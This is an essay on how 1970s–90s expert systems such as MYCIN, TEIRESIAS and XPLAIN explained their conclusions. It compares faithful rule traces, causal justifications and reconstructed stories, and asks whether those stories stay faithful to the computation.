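# Storytelling explanations for expert systems and their faithfulness to the computation

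## What an expert system computes and what there is to explain

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions in a narrow field, such as diagnosing infections or repairing engines, by applying the knowledge of human experts, usually written as if-then rules. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, companies adopted them widely in the 1980s, and the name mostly fell out of use in the 1990s. From early on, builders wanted these programs to explain their conclusions, since few doctors or engineers will act on a machine's conclusion without reasons. The obvious material for an explanation was the trace, the stored record of the steps the program had executed, but most users found it hard to follow. Some builders therefore wrote a second program to compose a story, an account in ordinary language that leads from the facts of the case to the conclusion. Such a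 story can depart from the steps the first program took, which raises the question of whether readers can still learn anything true about the computation from it.

### Rules and the machinery that applies them

The best-known expert system is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began building in 1972 to advise doctors on which drugs to use for bacterial infections. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, wrote it as his doctoral work, together with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* says that an expert system should solve complex problems at an expert's level, be understandable to people, and take in new knowledge easily. In its first grant application, in October 1973, the group already promised a program that could explain its medical knowledge and justify its recommendations.

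The wish to make the program understandable had some influence on its design. The team first considered storing medical facts in a network of linked concepts, as an earlier program had done to answer questions about South American geography. They chose rules instead, partly because Cohen and Axline found them easier to understand and could follow and criticise the resulting chains of inference. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a program by its rules, although these rules contained Cohen and Axline's own knowledge.

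A program like MYCIN has two main parts, a knowledge base of facts and rules about the subject and a general inference engine that applies those rules to a particular case. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey analyses one MYCIN rule at length. Roughly, if the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the type is bacterial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then there is evidence that the cause is *E. coli* (with a strength of 0.4) or *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2). The numbers express how strongly the conditions support each conclusion, with 1.0 being definite.

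Most such rules are rules of thumb. MYCIN's developers give the example of opening a safe that has three dials. Listening for the tumblers to drop is much quicker than trying every combination, but it may fail, whereas trying every combination is certain to work. A program can therefore apply a rule of thumb correctly and still reach a false conclusion, which is one reason a record of correctly applied rules does not show whether the conclusion is right.

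The inference engine can chain rules in either direction. Suppose one rule leads from A to B and another from B to C. An engine that chains forward starts from the known fact A, concludes B, and from B concludes C. An engine that chains backward starts with C as its goal. It finds a rule that would establish C if B were true, then a rule that would establish B if A were true. If no rule establishes A, the program asks the user. The argument for C is the same in both cases, but the consultation feels quite different because a backward-chaining program asks questions to establish a particular goal. MYCIN worked mainly in this way, and its makers sometimes called it an evidence-gathering program.

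### One verdict and three explanations

The following example is invented. It resembles one that Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, used in his survey of the field, where a program blames a dead engine on a clogged fuel filter, but the rules and the facts of the case are new. They also leave out MYCIN's numbers, so that each rule either applies or does not. The knowledge base holds two rules:

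- Rule 1: if the engine coughs, there is a fuel fault.
- Rule 2: if there is a fuel fault and the car is over eight years old, the fuel filter is clogged.

A mechanic opens a case record for a woman's car and types in a remark that the car smells of petrol. The program starts from its goal of establishing whether the fuel filter is clogged. Only Rule 2 can establish that, and its first condition is a fuel fault. The record contains nothing about a fuel fault, so the program goes to Rule 1, which concludes that there is a fuel fault if the engine coughs. No rule concludes that an engine coughs, so the program prompts the owner for the answer. She answers yes, and the program records a fuel fault. It then returns to Rule 2, which also requires the car's age, and prompts her again. She answers eleven years, and the program concludes that the filter is clogged. Neither rule uses the remark about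 the smell, so the mechanic could delete it without changing the program's questions or its conclusion.

The owner would like to know why the program blames the filter. Suppose that she gets the trace, put into English:

> You answered that the engine coughs. By Rule 1, there is a fuel fault. You answered that the car is eleven years old. By Rule 2, the fuel filter is clogged.

Or she might get a causal account:

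> Fuel filters collect dirt over the years. A clogged filter lets too little petrol through, and a starved engine coughs.

Or a separate program, with the case record and the verdict in front of it, might build her a story:

> Your engine is coughing and the car smells of petrol. Both are signs of trouble in the fuel supply, and the trouble is a clogged filter.

Only the trace tells her what the program did. It contains the two facts that the program used and the two rules that it applied, and nothing else. (It does leave out the search, which ran backward from the verdict to the questions. But the program drew its conclusions in the order in which the trace gives them.)

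The causal account describes cars, and it would be just as true if the program had reached its verdict by different rules or at random, because nothing in the knowledge base concerns dirt or the flow of petrol. It does help explain why anyone would write a rule that connects an old car with a clogged filter, which the trace does not show.

The story misrepresents how the program reached its verdict, although it reads well, gives the right verdict, and states only true facts about the car. It offers the coughing and the smell of petrol as grounds, but the program used only the coughing. It also omits the car's age, without which there would have been no verdict. If the owner reads the story and then remembers that she spilled a can of petrol in the boot last week, she will reasonably trust the verdict less, even though the smell had no part in it. Her neighbour, whose six-year-old car also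 coughs and smells of petrol, will expect the same verdict from the program and will not get it.

The trace is still not sufficient on its own. Suppose instead that the owner had the filter replaced a month ago. She learns from the trace that the program used the age of the car, and from the causal account that what matters is how long the filter has been collecting dirt, for which the car's age is only a proxy. Together they let her see that the verdict is probably wrong and where the error lies, but if she had only one, she would have to work out the other herself. The story doesn't help her, since it does not mention age in any form.

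### Reaching a conclusion and defending it

So there are at least two things to explain. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, separates explanations of the world, such as how the heart works, from explanations of decisions, such as the steps a program took to reach a diagnosis. Southwick makes much the same distinction with the example of a dog that comes in soaking wet. The rain outside explains why the dog is wet, but not how somebody indoors concluded that it was raining.

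Explaining how a program reached its conclusion also differs from justifying it, which means giving the reasons the conclusion is sound. Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, compares the program to a cook, who can bake a good cake from a recipe without knowing why it contains baking powder. The programmer needed the reasons to write the program, but the program can run without them. Clancey gives a medical example from MYCIN, whose rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight does not include the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A trace, however detailed, can therefore show that the rule applied but not why the rule is sound.

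Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) warn in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, that a justification may aim to get the user to accept a result. Their example is an assurance that the program draws on the best physicians in the country. If the garage made the same claim about its mechanics, the owner would learn nothing about her filter or the two rules, even if the claim were true.

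The car example also shows the difference between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the program reached its output, and plausible if a human reader finds it convincing. The trace is faithful, whether or not the owner finds it convincing. The story about the smell is plausible but unfaithful to the program's grounds. An explanation can also be both. Suppose the second program had written that coughing points to the fuel supply, and that the diagnosis for a fuel supply problem in a car more than eight years old is a clogged filter. That is also a story, and it is hard to fault as a report of what happened. The story about the smell is unfaithful because of the facts chosen for it, and readable prose does not require that choice.

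How much faithfulness matters depends partly on what the explanation is for. Southwick lists several uses: assuring the user that the reasoning is logical, persuading her that an unexpected conclusion is appropriate, training people, and helping the designer find faulty inferences. A designer looking for a bad rule needs a faithful account, since a story about petrol fumes would send him looking for a rule that does not exist. If the only aim were to persuade, a plausible story would be enough. But Southwick points out that an explanation may leave a user happy with a conclusion without giving her what she would need to refute it, and he proposes judging an explanation by how well it enables her to act on the conclusion or refute it. The story about the smell does badly by that measure, as the example of the owner with the new filter shows.

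Swartout notes that when programmers store explanatory text separately from the code, either can change without the other, so it is hard to guarantee that they still agree. If the garage raises the limit in Rule 2 from eight years to ten, an explanation that the program generates from the rule changes too, but a stored sentence about cars over eight years old stays the same until somebody edits it.

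### Three views of what should do the explaining

The people who built explanation facilities for expert systems held roughly three views. The first is that showing the rules a program applied is enough to explain its conclusion. The second is that an explanation must draw on the knowledge used to build the system, because the rules leave out the reasons behind them. The third, which Wick and Thompson (1992) defend in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, is that an explanation is a story constructed by a separate process, which often substantially reorganises the reasoning and adds information to support the result.

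Wick's list of the field's core ideas also includes the idea that a program can explain its strategy as well as its individual steps. In a garage, that would mean telling the owner why the program investigated the fuel system before the ignition. Such an explanation also requires someone to write down knowledge that ordinary rules leave implicit, so it fits best with the second view.

Wick distinguishes the line of reasoning, the steps by which the system reached its conclusion, from the line of explanation, the steps by which the explanation leads the reader to that conclusion. The two are the same in a plain trace but can differ when a separate process produces the explanation. In the story about the smell, both lines start with the coughing and end with the filter, but the steps in between differ.

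According to Mueller and colleagues, who include Clancey, the last of the three camps was not the only one that wanted stories. They write that Wick and Thompson's main goal, like MYCIN's, was to build a program that tells "explanatory stories", in which the information runs coherently from the data to the conclusion. This describes Wick and Thompson well but is slightly generous to MYCIN, since Clancey had earlier found that the program's explanations consisted entirely of its rules and goals. Still, a chain of rules does lead from data to a conclusion, and Cohen and Axline had been able to read such chains as arguments. If the review is right about the shared aim, the disagreement is about what a story may contain, and in particular whether it may include the smell of petrol when no rule used it.

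## The view that the record of the rules is the explanation

If a story about a program may contain only what the program did, the simplest story is a printout of the rules it applied. MYCIN's builders came to this position through debugging. According to Southwick, the first version could print an English translation of the rule it was working on. When that was not enough, the group made the program keep a record of its rules and gave the user two commands for examining it, WHY and HOW. Many vendors of expert-system shells, which are expert systems sold without any rules, later copied the two commands with small variations.

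### Climbing and descending the goal tree

The record stores MYCIN's backward chain of goals as a tree, in which each new goal hangs below the rule that needed it. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print part of a consultation about an unidentified bacterium. At question 15, the branch in use runs like this:

- The goal is the organism's identity. Rule 3 could establish it, but needs the organism's category.
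- The category therefore becomes a goal. Rule 37 could establish it, but needs to know whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.
- No rule establishes that, so the program asks the doctor.

Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. The program first restates the question as why it is important to determine whether the infection came from the hospital. Then it prints the goal one level up, which is to determine the organism's category, and the rule that connects the two. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. The condition still open is whether the patient caught it in hospital. If not, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

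A second WHY goes up another level, and the program prints Rule 3, which uses the category to work out the identity. HOW goes down the levels instead. When the doctor types HOW with the number of the condition about oxygen, the program prints the conclusions behind it, 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the doctor types HOW for the staining result, the program prints "You said so" with the number of the question, and the chain ends there.

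The owner of the coughing car could use the same commands. If she entered WHY when the program asked for the car's age, it would show Rule 2, with the fuel fault established and the age still unknown. She could also use HOW to trace the fuel fault through Rule 1 back to her answer about the coughing.

Nobody writes these answers in advance. MYCIN's rules use about 60 basic functions, each with an English template containing blanks. A new rule built from the same functions therefore gets its English version automatically.

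The WHY and HOW commands answer only a narrow range of questions, and only during the consultation. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, therefore described two modules. A "reasoning status checker" handles these commands, and a "general question answerer" takes questions in English, including after the program has printed its results. The second module processes English crudely. It looks up words in a dictionary of about 1,400 words, compares the result with about 50 patterns to find the type of question, and passes the question to a routine that answers only that type. Some of the answers are still useful. When a doctor asks why the program ruled out streptococcus, the routine finds the one rule that could have concluded that the organism was streptococcus. It reports that the program never tried this rule because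 the rule requires a round organism and this one is a rod.

Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, argues that traces cannot explain why a conclusion is missing because they record only the rules that fired. But MYCIN's record also includes the rules that failed and the condition at which each one failed. Gilbert's stronger objection is that a conclusion can be missing for indefinitely many reasons, most of which nobody wants to hear, and a list of failed rules does not show which reason is relevant.

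Wick and Slagle (1989), in *An explanation facility for today's expert systems*, argued that the systems industry was already building could have an extensive explanation facility without any new technology. Their program, JOE, takes its questions from newspaper reporting: who, what, where, when, why and how. Southwick reports that what, why and how return ordinary trace information. To answer "who", JOE records the author of each data entry, and to answer "when", it stamps each value with a time. With JOE, the car's owner could have learned that it was the mechanic who typed in the remark about petrol, and when he did so. (Three years later Wick was defending reconstructed stories with Thompson, so he evidently did not think this was the end of the matter.)

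### The case for printing what happened

Davis (1980) gives the fullest defence of this view in *Explanation*, which describes TEIRESIAS, a program that explains MYCIN's behaviour and helps experts correct its rules. Davis put accuracy ahead of comprehensibility and ease of use, though he admits he was tempted to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive or obscure. For instance, the first eight or nine questions of a consultation come from a start-up procedure with some odd mechanisms. If a doctor asks about these questions, TEIRESIAS shows the operations behind them, even when they make little sense to anyone but a programmer.

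His reason was that people had to be able to debug MYCIN with it. To demonstrate this, he removed one rule from the knowledge base and ran a consultation about a 34-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. MYCIN named two possible organisms, and the expert objected to one of them, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. TEIRESIAS printed the rule responsible, which gives weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas* when the organism is a gram-negative, facultative rod of unknown category. The expert typed HOW to find out why the category was unknown. Two rules could have supplied it, but both had failed. One required the patient to have caught the infection in hospital, which he had not. The other required, among other things, that the patient be a baby of about two months or less with meningitis. Both rules had failed correctly, so the knowledge base had to be missing a rule for patients like this one, and TEIRESIAS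 prompted the expert to enter it.

I doubt a smoother account would have revealed the gap. Suppose a second program had written that gram-negative rods are sometimes *Pseudomonas*. That is true and overlaps with the rule, but it omits the unknown category, which was the only clue to the gap.

Still, this is one demonstration, in which the person who built TEIRESIAS used it to find a planted fault. It shows that an expert can find a missing rule this way, but not how often a doctor who had not built the system would.

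Davis also says that the approach suits only some programs. Replaying the steps of a computation explains it only if the steps are the right size. A chess program's report that it "picked the best choice" would be too coarse to explain anything, and a list of operations on the machine's registers would be too fine. MYCIN's rules are about the right size because doctors supplied them. A program could instead diagnose by computing probabilities with Bayes' theorem, but Davis could not imagine what it could usefully print halfway through, since doctors do not normally reason that way.

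### What the rules leave out

Clancey found the limits of the trace when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students in a program called GUIDON. Students want to know why a rule is true and why a good doctor would think of it at that point, and the rules contain neither explanation. He divides the missing knowledge into support, structure and strategy, and shows that the rule about corticosteroids and meningitis depends on all three.

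Support is the reason the rule holds, which here is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. Structure is the classification the rule relies on, for example that steroid treatment is one of several things that compromise a patient's defences, and that the organisms in the rule's conclusion are all gram-negative rods. Strategy is the plan for deciding what to consider next, in this case to look for anything that would widen the range of possible causes. MYCIN has so little explicit structure that its knowledge base doesn't include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

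The rule against giving tetracycline to young children became the standard example of missing support. Clancey recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he joined the project in January 1975 and by April had written an essay on why this rule was so hard to understand. WHY can only print the rule, not the reason for it, which is that the drug harms the child's teeth. A doctor needs that reason to judge whether breaking the rule would be reasonable or reckless when the infection might kill the child. Wallis and Shortliffe give a second example, a rule for prescribing the antibiotic carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside, which does not mention that the two drugs reinforce each other.

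People in the field call such rules compiled knowledge. Clancey thinks the term is mostly wrong to suggest that experts reasoned through the intermediate steps and then cut them when they wrote the rules. Physicians asked to justify rules they believed and followed often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. On his account, the steps drop out because they are the same from one patient to the next. If so, a bare trace may be closer to an experienced doctor's thinking than a fuller explanation would be, and the omission mainly hurts students and anyone with an unusual patient. By 1993, Clancey also claimed less for the reasons themselves, describing them as rationales composed after the fact that help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

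The rules also contain conditions that are there for reasons other than medicine. Clancey's example is Rule 535, which gives some evidence for two particular bacteria if five conditions hold:

| Condition | Why it is in the rule |
|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis | Sets the context, and makes the program settle this goal first |
| There is only circumstantial evidence | Sets the context |
| The meningitis is bacterial | Sets the context, and comes up only after meningitis |
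| The patient is over 17 | Keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic |
| The patient is an alcoholic | The medical evidence |

A trace prints all five conditions in the same form. Clancey reports that in the vast majority of MYCIN's rules, only one condition remains after he removes those that set the context or screen out pointless questions. The age condition belongs in the trace because it affects what the program does: the rule would not apply to a sixteen-year-old alcoholic. But a reader could easily mistake it for a medical claim that drinking leads to this kind of meningitis only in adults.

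Traces also contain too much detail. Gilbert reports early complaints that they cite internal procedures such as arithmetic, repeat any deduction the program made twice, and give minute detail to users who want an overview. Southwick adds that expert systems contain housekeeping rules, and that the programmers' variable names appear in the explanations. MYCIN has a rule that if an organism is gram-positive and a rod, its category is gram-positive rods. Rule 3, which the doctor reached with the second WHY above, is translated into English as a test of whether organisms "agree with respect to the following properties: air conformation". Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, also point out that getting a coherent argument from a long chain of rules is very difficult.

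Gilbert doubts that shorter traces would be enough for most users. A trace describes one case, and to learn anything general from it, the reader has to work out which details mattered. Someone debugging the system already knows enough about the rules to do this, but the typical user does not.

Clancey and Swartout each responded by building systems that store more of the missing knowledge, NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN.

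### Whether a trace is faithful by definition

A trace can be unfaithful, as well as tedious or shallow, even though the program's own rules produce the text. A good deal of processing happens between the rules and the screen, and each step can introduce errors.

One step is selection. TEIRESIAS lists failed rules only when an expert is looking for a fault, and omits them for everyone else. It also lets the user climb several levels at once. WHY 4 covers roughly four-tenths of the distance to the top of the tree, where the length of each step is

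−log(CF)

and CF is the certainty factor, the number attached to the rule's conclusion. A definite rule (CF = 1) therefore has length zero, and a rule with a factor of 0.2 counts for about fifteen times as much as one with 0.9. In Davis's example, the compressed answer connects the question directly to the choice of which organisms to treat, and skips two intermediate goals. Everything in the answer is true. But the formula decides how much to leave out without any regard for what the reader knows, and Davis says himself that it has no formal justification.

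Translating the rules into English can also mislead. In English, one of MYCIN's conditions is that the category of the organism is not known with certainty, but the program tests whether some category has a certainty factor of at least 0.2 but less than 1. A category with a factor of 0.1 fails the test, even though it is not known with certainty. Davis found that phrases like this were often unclear, so TEIRESIAS prints the numerical range at the end of the explanation.

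When a doctor asks how the program knows that an organism is *E. coli*, Scott and colleagues have it list the cumulative certainty after each rule (0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74) without the arithmetic that combines them. That arithmetic could easily be added, but what the certainty factors mean is a harder problem. Clancey found that in MYCIN's causal rules the number generally mixes how probable a cause is with how important it is to consider when choosing treatment. A doctor who reads 0.4 therefore sees the exact number the program used but can't tell whether the cause is fairly likely or just dangerous to overlook.

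The order of events is mostly unexplained too. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order people entered them. It asks about alcohol before steroids, for example, because somebody entered Rule 535 before Rule 543. If a doctor wonders about this order, WHY prints Rule 535, which correctly states what the answer will be used for but not why the question comes now. Rule authors also arranged the conditions within some rules to make the program pursue certain goals first, and Davis notes that the system doesn't mark which rules these are.

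More generally, the explanation program reads the rules but not the inference engine's code. Scott and colleagues did not try to make it read that code. Instead, the programmers wrote what they knew about the engine into the question-answering routines. Davis reports that almost any change to the way MYCIN controls its reasoning requires a matching change to TEIRESIAS. Swartout warned that code can change while a stored text explanation stays the same, and this problem therefore applies to traces too, though to a smaller part of them. MYCIN's final choice of drugs was also meant to cover all the likely organisms with few drugs and few side effects. Much of this step was written as ordinary program code rather than rules, so TEIRESIAS could not explain it.

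TEIRESIAS goes beyond the record in at least one place, even though its builder put accuracy above everything else. MYCIN asks certain standard questions about every culture, such as which part of the body it came from, because doctors are used to giving that information. No rule prompts these questions, so WHY has no rule to print. TEIRESIAS instead answers that the site is one of the standard attributes, which is faithful, and then searches the knowledge base for rules that could use the site. Because many of those rules concern the identity of an organism, it adds that the site is very important for determining identity. This is true and probably helpful, but the search that supplied this reason ran after the question was asked and played no part in producing it.

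A trace can faithfully show which rules succeeded, on which facts, and with what conclusions. It can also show the rules that failed, if the program records and prints them. This is most of what matters to somebody repairing the knowledge base, and I think Davis was right to protect the trace from embellishment.

A doctor treating a patient often wants to know something other than which rule the program is using. In another of Davis's examples, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor asks WHY, MYCIN shows a rule that treats a hospital infection as weak evidence (0.2) for *Pseudomonas*. The doctor might then naturally ask why it suggests *Pseudomonas* in particular. The reason is that some bacteria are very common in hospitals, but the program does not contain that fact. Davis accepts that such a chain of questions has to stop somewhere, but MYCIN cannot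 answer even the first one, and another WHY would only move up to the next goal. TEIRESIAS does at least print its interpretation of the question above each answer, so a doctor who meant something else can see that it was misread.

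## The view that explanations must come from the knowledge that built the system

MYCIN could not justify its tetracycline rule because nobody had stored the reason for it. Swartout, Clancey, Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris concluded that builders should store such reasons in a form that a program can use. If the system's own knowledge is complete enough, an explanation can be readable without adding anything from outside the system.

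### What doctors asked the Digitalis Advisor

Swartout worked on the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that recommends doses of the heart drug digitalis. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is not much smaller than a poisonous one. The drug also makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. Doctors call this increased automaticity, and it can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening heart rhythm. Too much calcium in the blood, too little potassium and damage to the heart muscle also increase automaticity, so a patient with any of these should get less digitalis.

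*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) reports that in the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud, which Swartout tried to answer. Some asked how the program had calculated a figure. The program could answer these questions itself by translating its code into English. Others wanted a justification. One asked why the program was recommending a temporary reduction, and Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. Users also asked about wording, such as whether abnormal but steady kidney function counted as "stable". Swartout did not formally analyze these sessions, but he chose to work on the requests for justification.

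The Advisor explained its reasoning badly. If a doctor asked why it needed the calcium level, it printed that it was trying to begin therapy, that this involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking the one due to calcium. For a patient with an underactive thyroid, it printed several steps that moved the condition from one internal list to another. It indicated that the dose would fall only through a line that set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67.

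### How XPLAIN writes a program and keeps the reasons

To capture the reasons that programmers normally leave out of the code, Swartout had a program he called the Writer do the programming and record its decisions. The Writer is the central part of XPLAIN and draws on two separate stores of knowledge.

The domain model holds facts. For digitalis it is a network of causes, in which raised calcium leads to increased automaticity and increased automaticity can lead to fibrillation. Nothing in it tells anyone what to do about this. Swartout compares it to what medical students learn in class in their first two years. The domain principles hold the procedures, which students pick up in the next two years by watching practitioners. Somewhat simplified, the principle about poisoning has three parts:

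- **Goal:** anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- **Domain rationale:** look for any finding that causes a dangerous change which more of the drug would also cause.
- **Method:** if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose, and otherwise leave it alone.

Neither digitalis nor calcium appears in the principle. The Writer gets from there to working code as follows:

1. It starts from the goal of administering digitalis and divides it into subgoals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity.
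2. It looks for the most specific principle that can achieve that subgoal and finds the one above.
3. It compares the rationale with the domain model. Raised calcium fits, because it can lead to fibrillation by way of automaticity and so can digitalis. Lowered potassium fits for the same reason.
4. It copies the method once for each match and fills in the blanks, so that one copy now reduces the dose of digitalis if calcium is high.
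5. It works out what should happen to a patient who has both findings.
6. It continues dividing goals until it reaches operations that the machine has built in, such as multiplication.

Step 5 takes more reasoning than the finished code suggests. The Writer first checks in the domain model that neither finding causes the other, because if one did, the program would reduce the dose twice for one underlying problem. It also checks that having both findings is worse than having one. If so, it places the two reductions one after the other. Finally, it looks for a way to reduce the dose by multiplying it by a number less than one, because repeated subtraction could make the dose negative.

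The Writer saves all this as a tree, the refinement structure, which connects the most abstract goal at the top to the code at the bottom. The tree includes the parts of the causal network that matched each rationale. When the Advisor asks for the potassium level and the doctor types "why?", XPLAIN locates the current step in the tree. It first states the goal above that step, anticipating toxicity. Then it puts the matched rationale into English, explaining that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to fibrillation. Finally, it gives the step itself, which is to lower the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor asks the same question about calcium soon after, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that notes the analogy with potassium.

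Builders can also tag the steps in a method that exist only for the computer's sake. XPLAIN leaves these steps out of its explanations for doctors but can print them for someone maintaining the program. Swartout credits the better explanations to the refinement structure and describes the part that produces the sentences as simple.

Unlike the account of dirt in fuel filters, which had no connection with the garage's program, these causal explanations give facts that shaped the program they explain. If somebody deleted the link between calcium and automaticity and ran the Writer again, the new Advisor would have no calcium check based on that link, and the explanation would disappear too.

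Writing the reasons down also exposed a mistake. The old Advisor treated myxedema, a disease of the underactive thyroid, as one of the conditions that make a patient more sensitive to digitalis. Myxedema did not fit the new principle because its effect did not add to those of the other conditions in the required way. Swartout and his colleagues went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up. It therefore belonged in the calculation of how fast the body clears the drug. The old trace had faithfully listed each step of the program's incorrect handling of myxedema, but nothing in it would have prompted anyone to look for the error.

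### What the design record leaves out

The refinement structure is the same for every patient. It shows why the Advisor would lower the dose for high calcium, but not whether a particular patient has high calcium or whether the program lowered the dose. To show that, XPLAIN needs a trace. The part that runs the Advisor can record each procedure as an event, with the values before and after it, and the English generator then describes the events in the past tense. In Swartout's example, the program found no damage to the heart muscle and no shortage of potassium. The patient's calcium was 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplied the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 and got 0.20. If a nurse had typed 13 instead of 10, this record would show the wrong value, but the justification would not change.

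The design record and the trace together still leave some questions unanswered. The causal network gives a reason for reducing the dose, but not for reducing it by a fifth. When the Writer needs a number, XPLAIN prompts the developer for it and puts it in the program without a justification. The old Advisor multiplied by 0.75 for high calcium and used a threshold of 10, and neither version contains a justification for its figures. Nor is there one for the formula that combines the signs of poisoning, which gives highly specific signs a weight of 4, moderately specific ones 2 and the rest 1. XPLAIN can print the formula neatly, but it cannot tell a doctor why the weights are not 3, 2 and 1.

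Swartout also notes that XPLAIN cannot explain the checks the Writer makes in step 5, because he had thought of them as matters for programmers. He came to think this was not entirely correct, since whether two conditions make each other worse is a medical question.

### Strategy and causes as separate knowledge

After finding three kinds of knowledge missing from MYCIN's rules, Clancey rebuilt the program to supply them. *NEOMYCIN*, by Clancey and Letsinger, describes a reorganised and extended version of MYCIN's knowledge for use in teaching. The new version's plan for making a diagnosis is a set of meta-rules, which are rules about how to proceed that do not mention any particular disease. In MYCIN, that plan was implicit in the order of the conditions within medical rules.

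Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, use this separation to explain strategy at two levels. A concrete explanation refers to the case at hand, while an abstract one gives the general principle, which a student can apply to other cases. A program that diagnoses car faults might explain concretely that it is asking about the spark plugs to tell an ignition fault from a fuel fault, or abstractly that it asks whatever best separates the two leading hypotheses. MYCIN could have given neither explanation, because its rules contained the medical details but did not explicitly represent competing hypotheses.

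A different approach puts the causes into the rules that the program runs. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype in which many rules lead from a cause to its effect, so the chain that the program follows is also a medical explanation. Because such chains can be long, the builders rate each concept for complexity and importance, and users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. By default, the explanation includes concepts whose complexity is between the user's level and two points above it. It also includes the two ends of the chain and any concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's level. A request for more detail raises the upper complexity limit by two points.

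Here is how the program treats a question about how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones:

| Concept in the chain | Complexity | Importance | Level 3 | Level 3, more detail | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | shown | shown | shown |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a chemical messenger) | 9 | 1 | | | |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | | | shown |
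| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | | shown | shown |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | shown | shown | shown |
| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | | shown | shown |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | | | |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | shown | shown | shown |

The beginner gets two short sentences, and both follow from the chain. This formula takes the reader into account, unlike the one TEIRESIAS used to shorten its explanations, but it depends on ratings that somebody has to assign by hand.

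Doctors mostly have to reason in the opposite direction, from a symptom to its cause, and there the explanation differs from the computation. In one example, the program infers from bilirubin in the fluid around a fetus that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. The explanation starts with the breakdown and describes how it leads to bilirubin in the fluid, then lists other possible sources, such as the mother's blood after an injury, to account for the uncertainty. That is a sensible way to explain the inference, but the strength of the inference comes from an expert's direct estimate, because calculating it from the causal rules would require the frequency of every possible cause, and hospitals rarely have those figures. The sentence about how bilirubin gets from the fetus into the fluid is stored text, which somebody wrote because the builders had not broken that step into rules.

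### A planner for the text

A group at the University of Southern California developed the Explainable Expert Systems framework after XPLAIN. The framework treats the wording of an explanation as a separate problem. In *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris describes an underlying design much like Swartout's, with separate stores for facts and methods, a program writer, and a design history. The framework records the execution trace separately.

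Her main example is a program that gives advice on improving code in the programming language Lisp. It recommends replacing the command SETQ with SETF. The program writer derives this recommendation, whereas an ordinary expert system would have contained it as a rule. The program writer starts with the goal of applying changes that make code easier to maintain. It finds no method for this, so it splits the goal into changes that affect one place in the code and changes that affect several. It then uses a definition in its store of facts to redescribe the first group as changes that replace a command with a more general one. Finally, it goes through the individual changes that fit this description, including the change from SETQ to SETF.

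The design history keeps these moves, which helps the framework answer follow-up questions. A user who asks why she should make the replacement learns that it makes her program easier to maintain. If she then typed "Why?" again, MYCIN would move up to the next goal and explain why maintainability was a goal, but most people would be asking why this replacement helps. The framework interprets the question that way and uses the redescription to answer that SETF works with a wider class of storage locations than SETQ. If she replies "Huh?" to the definition of that class, she gets examples. Paris notes that some Lisp programmers may not agree that the change helps, and thinks this makes it even more important that they can see the reason.

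A text planner composes these answers. It starts from a goal for the reader, such as persuading her to make the change, and searches a library of strategies drawn from explanations that people give one another. Each strategy breaks a goal into smaller ones, until the planner reaches single statements. The planner also uses a model of what the user knows and a record of the conversation. SETQ and SETF differ in many ways, but the planner picks the difference that matters for maintenance. It adds a definition only if the user needs one.

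The line of explanation can follow a very different order from the program's line of reasoning, but a condition on the planner's strategies limits this freedom. To persuade the user by appealing to a goal, the planner must find that goal above the recommended change in the design history. It chooses the most specific such goal that the user shares. This lets it present the most appealing of the program's real goals without inventing one.

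### The fidelity requirement

Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, make fidelity their first requirement. An explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning if users are to trust it. They conclude that the explanation facility must produce its text directly from the knowledge sources the system uses to solve problems. They rule out templates and prewritten text, which can stop matching the program, as Swartout had warned. The stored sentence about bilirubin would therefore be unacceptable.

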